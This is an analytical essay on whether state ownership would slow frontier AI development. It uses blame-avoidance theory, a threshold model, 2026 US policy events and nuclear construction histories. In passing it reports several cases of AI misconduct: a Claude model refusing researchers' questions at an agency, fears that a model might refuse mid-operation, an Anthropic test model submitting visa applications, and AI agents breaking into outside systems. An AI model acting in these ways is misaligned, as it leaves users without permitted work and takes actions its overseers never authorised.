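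The British political scientist Christopher Hood, in *The Blame Game* (2011), sorts blame avoidance by what the avoider changes. Presentational strategies change the story, through spin or by keeping a low profile. Agency strategies change who is formally responsible, for example by delegating a decision to a contractor. Policy strategies change the work itself, for example when officials follow a protocol to the letter or drop a service that might go wrong. Spin barely delays a project, since press officers can do it while engineers keep working, but following a protocol can add months. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) also distinguish blame avoidance in anticipation of criticism from that in reaction to it. The anticipatory kind causes most of the delay to a project.

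Delegation can speed up or slow down decisions. A contractor-run laboratory gives the minister someone else to blame, which may make the minister more willing to approve an ambitious plan. An independent safety board also absorbs blame, but it adds another body that has to agree.

Hood expects politicians and senior managers to claim credit as well as avoid blame, according to a review of his book on an LSE blog. The research note *On credit and blame* says that analysts often invoke both motives without understanding them well. Voters may also be more even-handed than Weaver supposed. When European governments changed unemployment benefits and pensions, voters seem to have rewarded expansions about as much as they punished cuts. If so, a government might gain nearly as much from a successful AI model as it would lose from a failed one, although little of the gain would reach the official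 who approved it.

### The approval threshold

Suppose an official who approves a step gains c if it succeeds and loses b if it fails, while refusing brings her no gain or loss. If the chance of success is p, approving the step is worth pc − (1 − p)b to her. She approves only if that is more than zero, so p must exceed b/(b + c).

These numbers are illustrative, since b and c stand for careers and reputations, which have no common unit. If b is 9 and c is 1, the official wants at least a 90 percent chance of success. A founder with shares in the company might have b equal to 1 and c equal to 3, which gives a threshold of 25 percent. If a training run has a 60 percent chance of working, the founder goes ahead and the official refuses, even if they agree about the odds and how much the public would benefit.

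If the official is also blamed for holding back while a rival advances, she loses some amount h by refusing. She then approves if pc − (1 − p)b is greater than −h, which means that p must exceed (b − h)/(b + c). With h equal to 5, her threshold falls from 90 percent to 40 percent. With h equal to 9, she would approve a step that will probably fail rather than take the blame for waiting.

The argument that a state developer would be slow can reverse, mainly because officials can also be blamed for delay. That blame makes the official much bolder, even though a failure still hurts her nine times as much as a success helps her, as the argument assumes. The argument therefore depends on nobody blaming officials for being late, an assumption its supporters seldom state.

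Founders also lose from waiting, because a rival may take their customers. If that loss is 0.5, the founder's threshold falls to 12.5 percent, and the official, at 40 percent, is still more cautious. A rival alone therefore speeds up the official, but not enough to make her faster than a private lab. She would be faster only if the blame for waiting rose well above the founder's loss from waiting, which is most likely when officials see the contest as a matter of national survival.

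A minimum required chance of success implies a specific delay only if waiting improves the odds. Suppose a step starts with a 30 percent chance of success, and each month of testing halves the chance of failure. The chance of success is then 65 percent after one month, 82.5 percent after two and just over 91 percent after three.

| Decision-maker | b | c | h | Threshold | Months of testing before approval |
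|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official whom nobody blames for waiting | 9 | 1 | 0 | 90% | 3 |
| Official with a rival advancing | 9 | 1 | 5 | 40% | 1 |
| Official blamed as much for waiting as for failure | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0% | 0 |
| Founder without a rival | 1 | 3 | 0 | 25% | 0 |
| Founder with a rival advancing | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 12.5% | 0 |

If a model needs four such approvals, one after another, caution adds a year when the official has no rival and four months when the official has one. If public money lets the state do in eight months the work that takes a private lab twelve, the project takes 20 months in total without a rival and 12 with one, the same as the private lab.

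If testing can't improve the odds, the cautious official rejects the project instead of delaying it. Adding approvers makes rejection more likely. If five people must all agree, and each independently approves four out of five proposals, only about a third get through.

The default affects officials' decisions as much as the size of the blame does. Under Senator Sanders's plan, companies could apparently proceed unless the commission voted to stop them. Suppose a commissioner would receive 3 units of blame for failing to stop something that went wrong, since the company did it, and 5 for blocking a product that a Chinese firm then launched. She would never vote to block, because she would be blamed less for allowing the product even if it were certain to fail. The same fear of blame would lead her to delay a project that needed her signature.

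### Cautious people and cautious organisations

The rule treats the official and the founder as the same sort of person facing different rewards. But government may attract people who dislike risk whatever their rewards. The evidence on this is mixed and comes mostly from workplaces very unlike an AI laboratory.

In 2000 the Dutch research organisation TNO surveyed workers across the economy and thanked everyone who finished with a choice of a gift voucher, a state lottery ticket or a donation to charity, each worth 25 guilders (about €11). Buurman, Delfgaauw and colleagues (2012), in *Public Sector Employees*, analysed the choices of 2,662 employees and found that 48 percent of those in the private sector took the lottery ticket, compared with 35 percent in the public sector.

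About half of this gap reflects who works in each sector. It shrank from 12.8 percentage points to 6.6 after Buurman and colleagues controlled for gender, education and other differences. Women, who were 11.6 points less likely to take the ticket, made up 42 percent of the public employees and 18 percent of the private ones. Public employees also had more education, and people with more education took the ticket less often.

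A gap of that size is weak evidence of how anyone would run a laboratory. The public employees worked mainly in schools, hospitals, nursing homes, welfare and government offices. Lotteries pay back less than they take in, so even someone indifferent to risk would choose the voucher unless they enjoyed gambling. Buurman and colleagues caution that the choice shows only how willing people are to take on a little extra risk. Private employees already face more risk at work, which could have shifted the result in the opposite direction.

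A large German household survey points in the same direction. In its 2004 round, people reported how willing they were to take risks. Christian Pfeifer found in a 2011 article that the less willing were more likely to work in the public sector, as Buurman and colleagues report in their review of earlier work. Two other studies used the same survey and found much the same, so the three papers amount to one piece of evidence. Self-description is also a weaker measure than a real choice, because public employees who think of civil servants as careful may describe themselves that way.

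Managers matter more for speed than employees in general, since they hold most of the approval points, and the evidence on them is different. *Are Public Managers More Risk Averse* reports a series of experiments that tested whether public and private managers chose differently when the same outcome was presented as a loss instead of a gain, and whether they favoured leaving things as they were. Public managers were no more risk-averse or attached to the status quo than private managers, and if anything they were less so. If that is right, the caution in public organisations doesn't come from the temperament of their managers.

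Bozeman and Kingsley (1998), in *Risk Culture in Public and Private Organizations*, measured organisations' risk culture, meaning how far managers believe that their colleagues and superiors take risks and encourage others to. They found no clear difference between public and private organisations as such. More cautious organisations had more red tape, a weaker link between performance and promotion, and closer involvement by elected officials. Managers reported more risk-taking where the mission was clear and managers trusted their staff. These findings rest on managers' impressions, so some of the pattern may come from frustrated managers describing everything around them as timid.

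The literature is thin. *Risk, Reform and Organizational Culture*, a 2004 chapter on the American tax authority's computer modernisation, found only a handful of studies with systematic evidence on risk-taking in public agencies, including Bozeman and Kingsley's.

If a government nationalised an AI lab, its first staff would be people who had chosen to work there when it was private, and their taste for risk would not change overnight. In the Dutch survey, public employees' years of service made no significant difference to how often they took the lottery ticket. That suggests that cautious people pick public jobs more than public jobs make people cautious, though a single survey can't follow anyone over time. Any effect of this kind would reach a nationalised lab slowly, through recruitment. The organisational conditions that Bozeman and Kingsley linked to caution could arrive at once, because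 a new owner can immediately put an elected politician over the director and cut the link between results and pay.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American politics in 2026 offers a test of how officials respond to blame for waiting. The defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued three memoranda on 9 January that put AI and speed first. Secretary Pete Hegseth followed them with a speech on 12 January, as Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) recounts. The strategy memo (Department of War, 2026) gave each of the department's "pace-setting" AI projects a named leader, who had to show progress to the deputy secretary every month and demonstrate something to users within six months.

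Hegseth also tried to change the consequences officials would face for delay. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, an official account, quotes him promising "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress". The barriers he named included testing, contracting and the "authority to operate", the security sign-off that can add months to a public computing project. He was blunter in his memo, which Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes. He wrote that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". (Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its operators intend.) In terms of the approval rule, he was telling his officials that h is greater than b.

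His department's dispute with Anthropic, the private lab that makes the Claude models, followed from the same outlook. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that nobody would use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted access for all lawful purposes. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that on 3 March Hegseth barred Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain under two statutes.

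The courts split over the two designations. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the one made under a statute that defines supply-chain risk in terms of sabotage by an adversary. The judge also found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, holding that the second statute covers risks that involve no hostile intent. The majority accepted the department's fear that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation. The government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and reported in mid-November that the company was challenging the ruling.

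In this case the private lab asked for limits and the state pressed to remove them, the opposite of what one would expect from the argument about bureaucratic caution. If the government had owned Anthropic, it could have dropped the limits without a lawsuit. The department also moved quickly. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court found that the department had skipped steps the law requires before such an exclusion, but held that the omission did no harm. A determined enough minister can evidently bypass procedures that would delay an ordinary official for months.

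Still, the case is weaker evidence about the pace of development than it looks. The Pentagon was a customer and the quarrel was about permitted uses, so removing the limits would not have produced a better model any sooner. Political control removed one source of caution, but the department also lost a supplier. Staff and contractors had to take time to find and remove a leading model from systems that already used it, and the department set itself a deadline of 30 September to end all its Anthropic-related work.

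### The White House and the Super Intelligence Force

President Trump has made the same argument about rivals on a larger scale. On 26 September 2026 he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He resists tighter rules, arguing that a slowdown could give Chinese firms an advantage, according to AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Three days after that remark, his vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

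On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates federal policy on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence". Its chair, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". The conservative site Townhall quotes him more fully in *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), where he adds that coming second increases the dangers from adversaries and that coming first would help the country deal with them. On that view, delay makes the country less safe, and an official who caused it would deserve the blame.

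The force's actions so far fit what its chair has said. It held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. It commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on cyberattacks, biological risks and the control of models, and discussed no new laws or rules. But its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents, after an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. One of them, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, is to build a system for labs to warn the government early of breaches and other failures.

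Two further steps followed. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to work with Clayton's. Its duties include advising on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", as the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) sets out. On 3 December officials met six companies that had signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what the companies agreed to:

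- by 31 December 2026, an internal team and an external auditor to monitor the safety of their models;
- by 31 January 2027, minimum standards for internal controls, and, as an aim, a first meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

None of these steps requires a lab to get permission before it trains or releases a model, even though AI agents had broken into outside systems over the preceding year and officials had good reason to fear blame for the next incident. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own work. Officials' concern about a race with China seems to have outweighed their fear of an accident, as the approval rule predicts when h is large.

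### Who takes the blame under public ownership

The administration can be bold partly because it doesn't own the labs. When a model breaks into someone's computers, officials can demand an explanation from the company, as the force did in its warning to the labs. Hood would call this an agency strategy, since formal responsibility stays with somebody else. If the United States took over a lab, the officials who ran it would be blamed for its failures, and b would rise just as the state gained the power to say no. The administration's conduct in 2026 is therefore better evidence about how governments treat private labs than about how they would run their own.

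The Pentagon's own AI projects come closer to state ownership because the secretary answers for them, and Hegseth still pushed for speed. But the contracting officer who signs the order and the assessor who accepts the security risk may face an audit long after the secretary has left. Earlier pressure for speed did not always reach such officials. The Pentagon's largest contracts took longer to award after it began measuring award times. Ministers tend to worry about being blamed for falling behind a rival, but that may not hurry subordinates who expect to be blamed for breaking a rule. A state developer could therefore announce an enormous programme within weeks and then take months over each approval.

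Leaders who want speed have to protect the officials who approve it. A cabinet secretary can sign a waiver personally and take the blame for haste, or a legislature can exempt the project and state in the law that it accepts more failures. American leaders did much of this for the atomic bomb. After the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, fear of falling behind also led the United States to build the hydrogen bomb over the objections of the government's scientific advisers. If officials lack such protection, threatening to punish those who block progress may only teach them to hide their doubts and keep better paperwork.

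Elections also shift the balance between blame for delay and blame for visible failure. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the Democratic majorities elected in November will investigate what the AI companies did over the previous two years. Committees that can compel testimony would make a visible failure more damaging for officials as well as companies, while the administration's view of China stays the same. In one agency, officials worried about being late could approve a cluster in 2026 that officials worried about being blamed have to switch on in 2028.

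## Checking the claim against state nuclear programmes

Nuclear projects provide a long record of governments attempting difficult technical work. Since 1942, armies, agencies, contractor-run laboratories and state companies have built bombs, plutonium factories and power stations, usually to a deadline. For each project, it helps to know who owned it, how long it took compared with its plan, and what caused any delay. The causes are the hardest to establish, because a project that runs ten years late usually has several, and its managers have reasons to blame the regulator or the contractor.

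### The Manhattan Project

The US Army directed the project that built the first atomic bombs, and its opening weeks fit the argument about caution. The Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District on 13 August 1942, according to OSTI's *The Manhattan Project*. Colonel James Marshall, who led the district, then delayed buying a site in Tennessee to study it further, while the scientists pressed him to buy at once. F. G. Gosling's history, *The Manhattan Project*, describes Marshall and his superiors as "disposed to move cautiously".

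The Army solved this by putting a bolder man above him. Leslie Groves took command in September and approved the Tennessee site within days. On 19 September he brought Donald Nelson, the head of the War Production Board, a letter he had written for Nelson to sign, which gave the project AAA, the highest priority rating for scarce materials. Nelson resisted until Groves threatened to go to the President, according to an account from Y-12, the weapons plant that the Army built on the Tennessee site.

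This priority was limited. To avoid attracting attention, the Army kept the project's overall rating level with other war construction and did not raise it to AA-1 until July 1944, according to the Manhattan District's *General Priorities Program*. The district could assign an AAA rating to particular orders when it could justify doing so.

Groves also spent money to save time. The blog post *It was much less than our total over-all spending* (Isegoria, 2025) quotes his memoir, where he recalls that nobody expected the project to cost as much as $100 million. It cost about $2 billion. Much of that went on pursuing several ways of getting material for a bomb at once. Nobody knew which was best, so the Army built plants for three methods of enriching uranium, as well as reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, to make plutonium. In July 1944 Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs,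 confirmed that Hanford's plutonium would go off too early in the simple gun-type bomb it had planned. The laboratory moved much of its staff to a harder design, implosion, and kept the gun design for uranium.

Private companies and universities did most of the work under contract. DuPont, which built and ran Hanford, was among the most cautious of them, and its caution saved time. Its engineers insisted on about a third more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for. When the first reactor started up in September 1944, xenon, a by-product nobody had planned for, absorbed so many neutrons that the reaction stopped. DuPont filled the spare channels with fuel and the reactor ran. Without those channels, the Army might have had to rebuild it.

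Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, told President Roosevelt in early 1942 that a bomb might be ready in 1944. The Army exploded the first one on 16 July 1945, 35 months after it created the Manhattan District and perhaps a year later than Bush had hoped. Most of the delay came from enrichment machinery that didn't work as designed and from trouble with plutonium. Official caution delayed the work by a few weeks at the start. In the earlier comparison of state and private developers, this means D was small and k, the factor by which the state sped up the work, must have been large. Nobody can say how large, because no private company tried to build a bomb in 1942.

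### The hydrogen bomb

In the autumn of 1949, the American government's own scientists advised it to hold back from developing the hydrogen bomb. That makes the bomb the closest historical match for the prediction that a state developer would be timid.

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the US bomb programme from the Army, then had to decide whether to start an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, or "Super". The General Advisory Committee (1949), its panel of outside scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October and advised against it, partly for practical reasons. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* explains that it was not clear the weapon would work, and that trying to build it would take resources from atomic bombs that could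 already deter the Soviet Union. Six of the eight members present also wrote that the dangers to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, objected in even stronger terms.

This was caution, but hardly the bureaucratic kind. The members were part-time advisers with little to fear from a failed project, and they objected to the weapon because it might succeed. Their advice did not protect them from blame either. In 1954 the commission held a hearing on Oppenheimer's loyalty that dwelt on this episode, and then withdrew his security clearance. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* printed an exchange in which he conceded under questioning that the majority had opposed the programme itself and not only a crash effort. Any official who followed the hearing would have learned that people can lose their careers for holding back, and that kind of blame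 raises h in the approval rule.

The approval itself took three months. The commissioners disagreed and told the President that they could not finally resolve the question, according to their memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work would continue, citing his duty to see that the country could defend itself. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hydrogen Bomb* (2014) reproduces his statement.

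Research at Los Alamos continued during the debate, so those three months were not a complete loss. They were also a small part of the 38 months between the Soviet test and the first American test of a full hydrogen device, on 1 November 1952. Most of the wait was due to an unsolved physics problem. The design that the laboratory was pursuing when Truman decided would not have worked, so a faster approval would have put more people to work on the wrong design. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found one that worked only in early 1951.

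Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded in his 1975 article *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advice Truman overruled had been basically correct. Whether or not he was right, the government heard a strong case for waiting from the people best qualified to make it, and went ahead because it feared a rival.

### Windscale

Britain's bomb programme was also a state monopoly, and its worst accident followed years of hurry. The two Windscale piles, on the coast of north-west England, were reactors that made plutonium. During commissioning in 1950, managers found that the first pile would run better if they trimmed metal from the fins of its fuel cartridges. They had this done on site because the schedule was too tight to send the cartridges back to the factory (Lowry, 2017).

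The pressure grew after the American hydrogen bomb test of March 1954. British ministers wanted a hydrogen bomb too, which required tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Daxue Sun describes how scientists had to make it in piles designed only for plutonium. On 10 October 1957 the first pile caught fire. It burned into the next day and spread radioactive material over the surrounding countryside.

Production pressure probably contributed to the accident, but the link is not proven. Lorna Arnold, the historian who studied it most closely, concluded that its precise cause was still unclear, according to Nuclear Engineering International. A uranium cartridge or one of the cartridges for making tritium may have failed.

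The United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, a public body, operated the Windscale piles and set up the committee of inquiry. The committee interviewed 37 people in nine days, according to the abstract of its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, kept the full report secret. This was presentational blame avoidance, and it did not slow the bomb programme. Britain tested its first fully successful hydrogen bomb on 8 November, four weeks after the fire. The authority never restarted either pile.

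### Britain's power stations

The same authority built Calder Hall, next to Windscale, in a little over three years, starting in 1953. The station opened in October 1956 as the first nuclear station to supply a national grid on an industrial scale, though its main purpose was to make more plutonium for weapons. So a public body finished a new kind of plant quickly when the armed forces wanted its plutonium.

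Dungeness B, on the Kent coast, went far worse. The customer was another public body, the Central Electricity Generating Board, which supplied England and Wales. Atomic Power Constructions, a private consortium, won the £89 million building contract in August 1965, according to Grace's Guide's *Dungeness B Nuclear Power Station*. The board expected power in 1970. Construction began in October 1965, but the first reactor did not reach the grid until April 1983 or enter commercial service until April 1985, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Dungeness B 1*. The second entered commercial service in April 1989, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Dungeness B 2*, more than 23 years after work started.

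The consortium was trying to scale up an advanced gas-cooled reactor from a 30-megawatt prototype to two 660-megawatt units, each with 22 times the prototype's output. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the scaling went badly, the consortium went into administration in 1969, and more delays and financing difficulties followed. This does not look like official caution, since the government had chosen a British design over American ones and the board had signed before the consortium had worked out the details. A more cautious customer would have waited for a finished design and might well have had its electricity sooner.

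The generating board's other reactors of this type took very different lengths of time to build. The board began Hinkley Point B in 1967, and the station was supplying power in 1976. It began Hartlepool in October 1968, but that station reached the grid only in August 1983, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Hartlepool A 1*. Britain had divided the work among rival consortia with different designs, so builders learned little from one another's mistakes.

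Sizewell B, in Suffolk, is better evidence for the argument about approval points. The generating board applied to build it in 1981. A public inquiry sat from January 1983 to March 1985, and the government gave consent in March 1987, six years after the application. Construction took about eight years, from 1987 to 1995, according to IMechE's *When Did Britain Last Build a Nuclear Power Station?* The board used a standard American design and had far less trouble than at Dungeness. But the six years of approvals came from planning law and public opposition to nuclear power, which a private applicant would also have faced.

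### One French utility, two records

France imported most of its energy, and in March 1974, a few months after oil prices had quadrupled, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced a large programme of nuclear reactors. The state-owned utility, Électricité de France (EDF), ordered long series of reactors from one manufacturer, which used a design licensed from the American company Westinghouse. The first reactors took five to six years to build, and by the end of the century EDF had more than fifty in service.

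In *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, Grubler (2010) calls the French nuclear programme arguably the most successful in any industrialised country. He credits central decision-making, standard designs and stable regulation for its short construction times. State ownership helped with the first two, since one public customer could commit to dozens of identical orders. Grubler also found that the real cost per kilowatt of capacity rose as the programme went on, a pattern he calls "negative learning by doing".

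Other economists dispute how far costs rose. In *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque used construction costs that the French state auditor published in 2012 and concluded that earlier studies had overestimated the increase. Reactors did become more expensive as EDF moved to larger models, but later units of the same size and type benefited from experience.

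French reactor construction slowed well before the end of the century. Chooz B1, the first of a new series of larger reactors, took from 1984 to 1996 to reach the grid. By then France had more generating capacity than it needed, so EDF had less reason to hurry.

EDF began building Flamanville 3, in Normandy, in 2007 and planned to finish it in 2012. *French Nuclear* (Maize, 2025) reports that the plant first supplied the grid on 21 December 2024, twelve years late. According to Nuclear Engineering International, its cost rose from an estimate of €3.3 billion to €22.6 billion including financing. A chapter heading in *La filière EPR*, a 2020 report by the state auditor, the Cour des comptes, describes the construction as an operational failure.

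The French state owned nearly all of EDF throughout, selling a minority of the shares in 2005 and buying them back in 2023, so a change of ownership can't explain the contrast. Other things had changed more. EDF started building the EPR, a larger and more complicated reactor, before its design was finished. France had begun no new reactor since 1991, so many of the people who knew how to build one had retired. Contractors made faulty welds, and in 2019 the nuclear safety authority ordered EDF to repair some that were very hard to reach. That order was caution by a public body, but it came seven years after the reactor was due to be finished, and the authority would have given it to any owner.

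EPR reactors were also late elsewhere. In Finland, a company owned mostly by industrial firms and municipal utilities, with a smaller share held by a state-controlled company, ordered Olkiluoto 3 from the French manufacturer Areva. Construction started in 2005 and was due to finish in 2009, but the reactor did not reach the grid until 2022. Chinese state companies took about nine years to build the first EPR at Taishan, four years longer than planned but much faster than either European plant.

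French officials now show more of the caution that the argument predicts. Dalton's *France ‘Far From Ready’ To Build Six New Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) reports that in January 2025 the state auditor, the Cour des comptes, called France "far from ready" to build six more reactors and urged the state to hold back the final investment decision until EDF had completed detailed studies and secured the money. The auditor's *La filière EPR* (2025) also asks EDF to finish reorganising its nuclear work and to separate its roles as customer and engineer. Waiting for a finished design would delay the start of construction but probably not its completion, given what happened at Flamanville when EDF did not wait.

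### Public and private builders in the United States

American reactors allow the fairest comparison between public and private owners, since both bought from the same few manufacturers and faced the same federal regulator. In 1986, the Energy Information Administration compared planned and actual construction times in *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs*. Reactors begun in 1966 and 1967 took 91 months on average against a planned 52, and those begun in 1974 and 1975 took 132 months against a planned 68. Utilities underestimated the remaining time even when their plants were 90 percent complete.

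Private utilities owned most of the plants, so these averages mostly reflect private projects. They are a useful comparison for the two best-known public builders, though the agency itself did not separate plants by owner.

The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal corporation that sets its own purchasing and hiring rules, at first built reactors at about the average speed. Browns Ferry 1, begun in 1967, entered commercial service in 87 months, slightly faster than the typical plant of that year. Sequoyah 1, begun in 1970, took about 133 months, compared with an average of 132 for its period. The authority's record then became much worse. Watts Bar 1 took from 1973 to 1996, and Watts Bar 2 entered service only in 2016. By 1985, when it shut down all its working reactors because of safety problems, the authority had cancelled eight planned units as demand for electricity fell short of forecasts.

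The Washington Public Power Supply System, a joint agency of local public utilities in Washington State, set out to build five reactors and finished one. It began building that reactor, WNP-2, in 1972, planned to have it running in 1977 and put it into service in December 1984. That took 148 months, 17 more than the average for plants begun in 1972 and 1973. The agency began the other four later and stopped work on all of them in the early 1980s. In 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, the largest municipal default in US history to that time, according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council.

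The magazine Financial History (2022) traces many of the agency's troubles to its own choices. The agency used different reactor types, engineering firms and construction managers for its first three plants, and told the firms to hurry by using "fast track" procedures. Strikes, bad weather and regulatory changes made things worse. Washington's public bidding law may have added to the confusion by leaving dozens of separate contractors on each site. If so, this is the clearest nuclear example of public purchasing rules lengthening a project, but the agency's impatience and inexperience did at least as much harm.

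Some of the reactors were unnecessary because demand was lower than forecast. In 1974 the region's utilities predicted average use of 19,199 megawatts in 1981–82, but actual use was 15,105, according to Financial History.

Private utilities did no better as a group, and their results varied widely. Florida Power & Light built St. Lucie 2 in about six years, finishing in 1983. Pacific Gas & Electric took 17 years to build Diablo Canyon 1, in California, where geologists found an earthquake fault offshore and engineers found mistakes in the plant's drawings. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *Financing the Nuclear Future*, which favours new reactors, acknowledges that investor-owned utilities have a poor record on time and cost. Its latest example is Vogtle, in Georgia, where a private utility led the project with several public partners. The first of the two new reactors there entered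 service in 2023, seven years later than originally planned.

How a utility managed construction seems to have mattered more than who owned it. The Energy Information Administration found that utilities that managed their own construction built plants for about 35 percent less, before interest, than those that hired outside managers. Their plants also got cheaper with experience, while plants built under outside managers did not. Both the Tennessee Valley Authority and Duke Power, a private company in the Carolinas, managed their own construction. The finding concerns cost, and the agency said more research was needed.

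The table compares planned and actual construction times. Times for the American averages and WNP-2 end at commercial service. Times for the other power stations end at the first supply of electricity, except for Calder Hall, where they end at the opening. A dash means no reliable plan is available.

| Project | Owner | Planned (years) | Actual (years) | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
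| Manhattan Project, from August 1942 | US government | About 2 | 2.9 | Enrichment plants; plutonium |
| Calder Hall, from 1953 | UK public authority | – | About 3 | – |
| Dungeness B, first reactor, from 1965 | UK state utility; private builder | About 5 | 17.5 | Scaling up an unfinished design; builder's collapse |
| First reactors of the Messmer plan | French state utility | – | 5 to 6 | – |
| Flamanville 3, from 2007 | French state utility | 5 | 17 | Unfinished design; lost skills; faulty welds |
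| Olkiluoto 3, from 2005 | Finnish company with mixed owners | 4 | 16.6 | Same new design; poor coordination |
| US average, begun 1966–67 | Mostly private | 4.3 | 7.6 | Changing regulation; management |
| US average, begun 1974–75 | Mostly private | 5.7 | 11 | Changing regulation; falling demand |
| WNP-2, from 1972 | Local public agency | About 5 | 12.4 | Management; changing regulation |

### Regulation, demand and standard designs

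American reactor construction slowed in the 1970s regardless of who owned the plants. Planning and building a reactor took six to seven years at the start of the decade and ten to eleven at its end, according to the Congressional Budget Office. A chart in AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again* shows that plants under construction during the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island took about 13 to 17 years.

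New safety rules are the leading explanation, because they often forced builders to redo finished work. *Study finds declining construction leadtimes for nukes being built*, from 1983, attributes half of the delay to regulation, 20 percent to labour and materials, and 22 percent to deliberate delays. The Energy Information Administration was less confident because it could not separate the effect of regulation from that of poor management. Both tended to go with long construction times.

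Regulation is a form of public caution, but regulators impose it on private plants too. A supporter of the argument could reply that state ownership would bring more regulation. The nuclear record doesn't settle this, because a government can also regulate its own reactors leniently. Comparisons of how strictly public and private plants follow safety rules bear more on safety than on speed. American AI labs need no licence to train a model, so AI so far has no counterpart to the largest single cause of delay in the American nuclear record.

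Demand also affects how quickly reactors are built. Utilities pay for overtime when they expect a shortage of electricity and let schedules slip when they have power to spare. *The effect of economic growth, oil prices* (2016) links construction times around the world to growth, oil prices and the use of standard designs. It also notes that in liberalised electricity markets reactors have to compete with gas plants, which repay their investors much sooner. France in 1974 had expensive oil, growing demand and a standard design.

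Michel Berthélemy and Lina Escobar Rangel examined standard designs in *Nuclear reactors' construction costs*, using French and American data. Slow construction raises costs, but expensive, complicated plants also take longer, so they modelled cost and construction time together. They found that builders finished sooner when the reactors under construction were less varied. Experience lowered costs only when the same engineering firm built the same model again. In *Principals, Agents, and the Learning Curve*, McCabe (1996) found that builders of steam-electric power plants learned less when they worked for a series of different customers, because the designs varied.

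A single state customer can therefore speed up repeated work, though Duke Power managed something similar as a private company. Frontier AI gets only part of this benefit. A state developer could build identical data centres one after another, but each new model is partly a first attempt, more like Dungeness B than the twentieth French reactor.

### Comparing countries

Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compiled the largest set of cost figures. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016) covers 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea. It uses "overnight" cost, which excludes interest during construction. According to *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, a summary by the Breakthrough Institute, the research group where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, the steep increases reported in earlier studies occurred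 mainly in the United States.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, objected that overnight costs leave out interest and accused the team of selecting its data, for instance by ignoring problems with the French figures. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, answered that their critics had confused the trend in actual costs with the gap between estimates and final costs. The objection about interest matters most for judging speed, because interest accumulates during delays and leaving it out removes their most direct cost. The study is therefore weak evidence on whether state builders are slow, even if its cost figures are right.

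In his master's thesis, *The decline of civil nuclear power programs*, Lambert (2021) compared ten countries and found that those with state-owned nuclear companies finished more of their reactors, and finished them faster. This is the opposite of what we would expect if state ownership slowed development through bureaucratic caution. He puts Russia, France, China, South Korea and India in the state-owned group, and the United States, Canada, Britain, Germany and Japan in the other.

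Two of Lambert's cases don't fit the pattern. Japan built quickly without a state-owned nuclear company, while India had one and took 9.4 years on average. Lambert treats the Japanese utilities' joint enterprise, which had some government funding, as nearly equivalent to state ownership. This makes his theory hard to refute, because he could reclassify any fast private builder the same way. He attributes India's slowness to a shortage of money and the foreign embargo on nuclear technology after its 1974 bomb test. India built its later reactors much faster.

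Another weakness of the grouping is that Britain and Canada count as countries without a state-owned nuclear company because they privatised theirs, even though public bodies built nearly all of their existing reactors. The decline of their nuclear programmes since then is weak evidence of how fast a state builder works.

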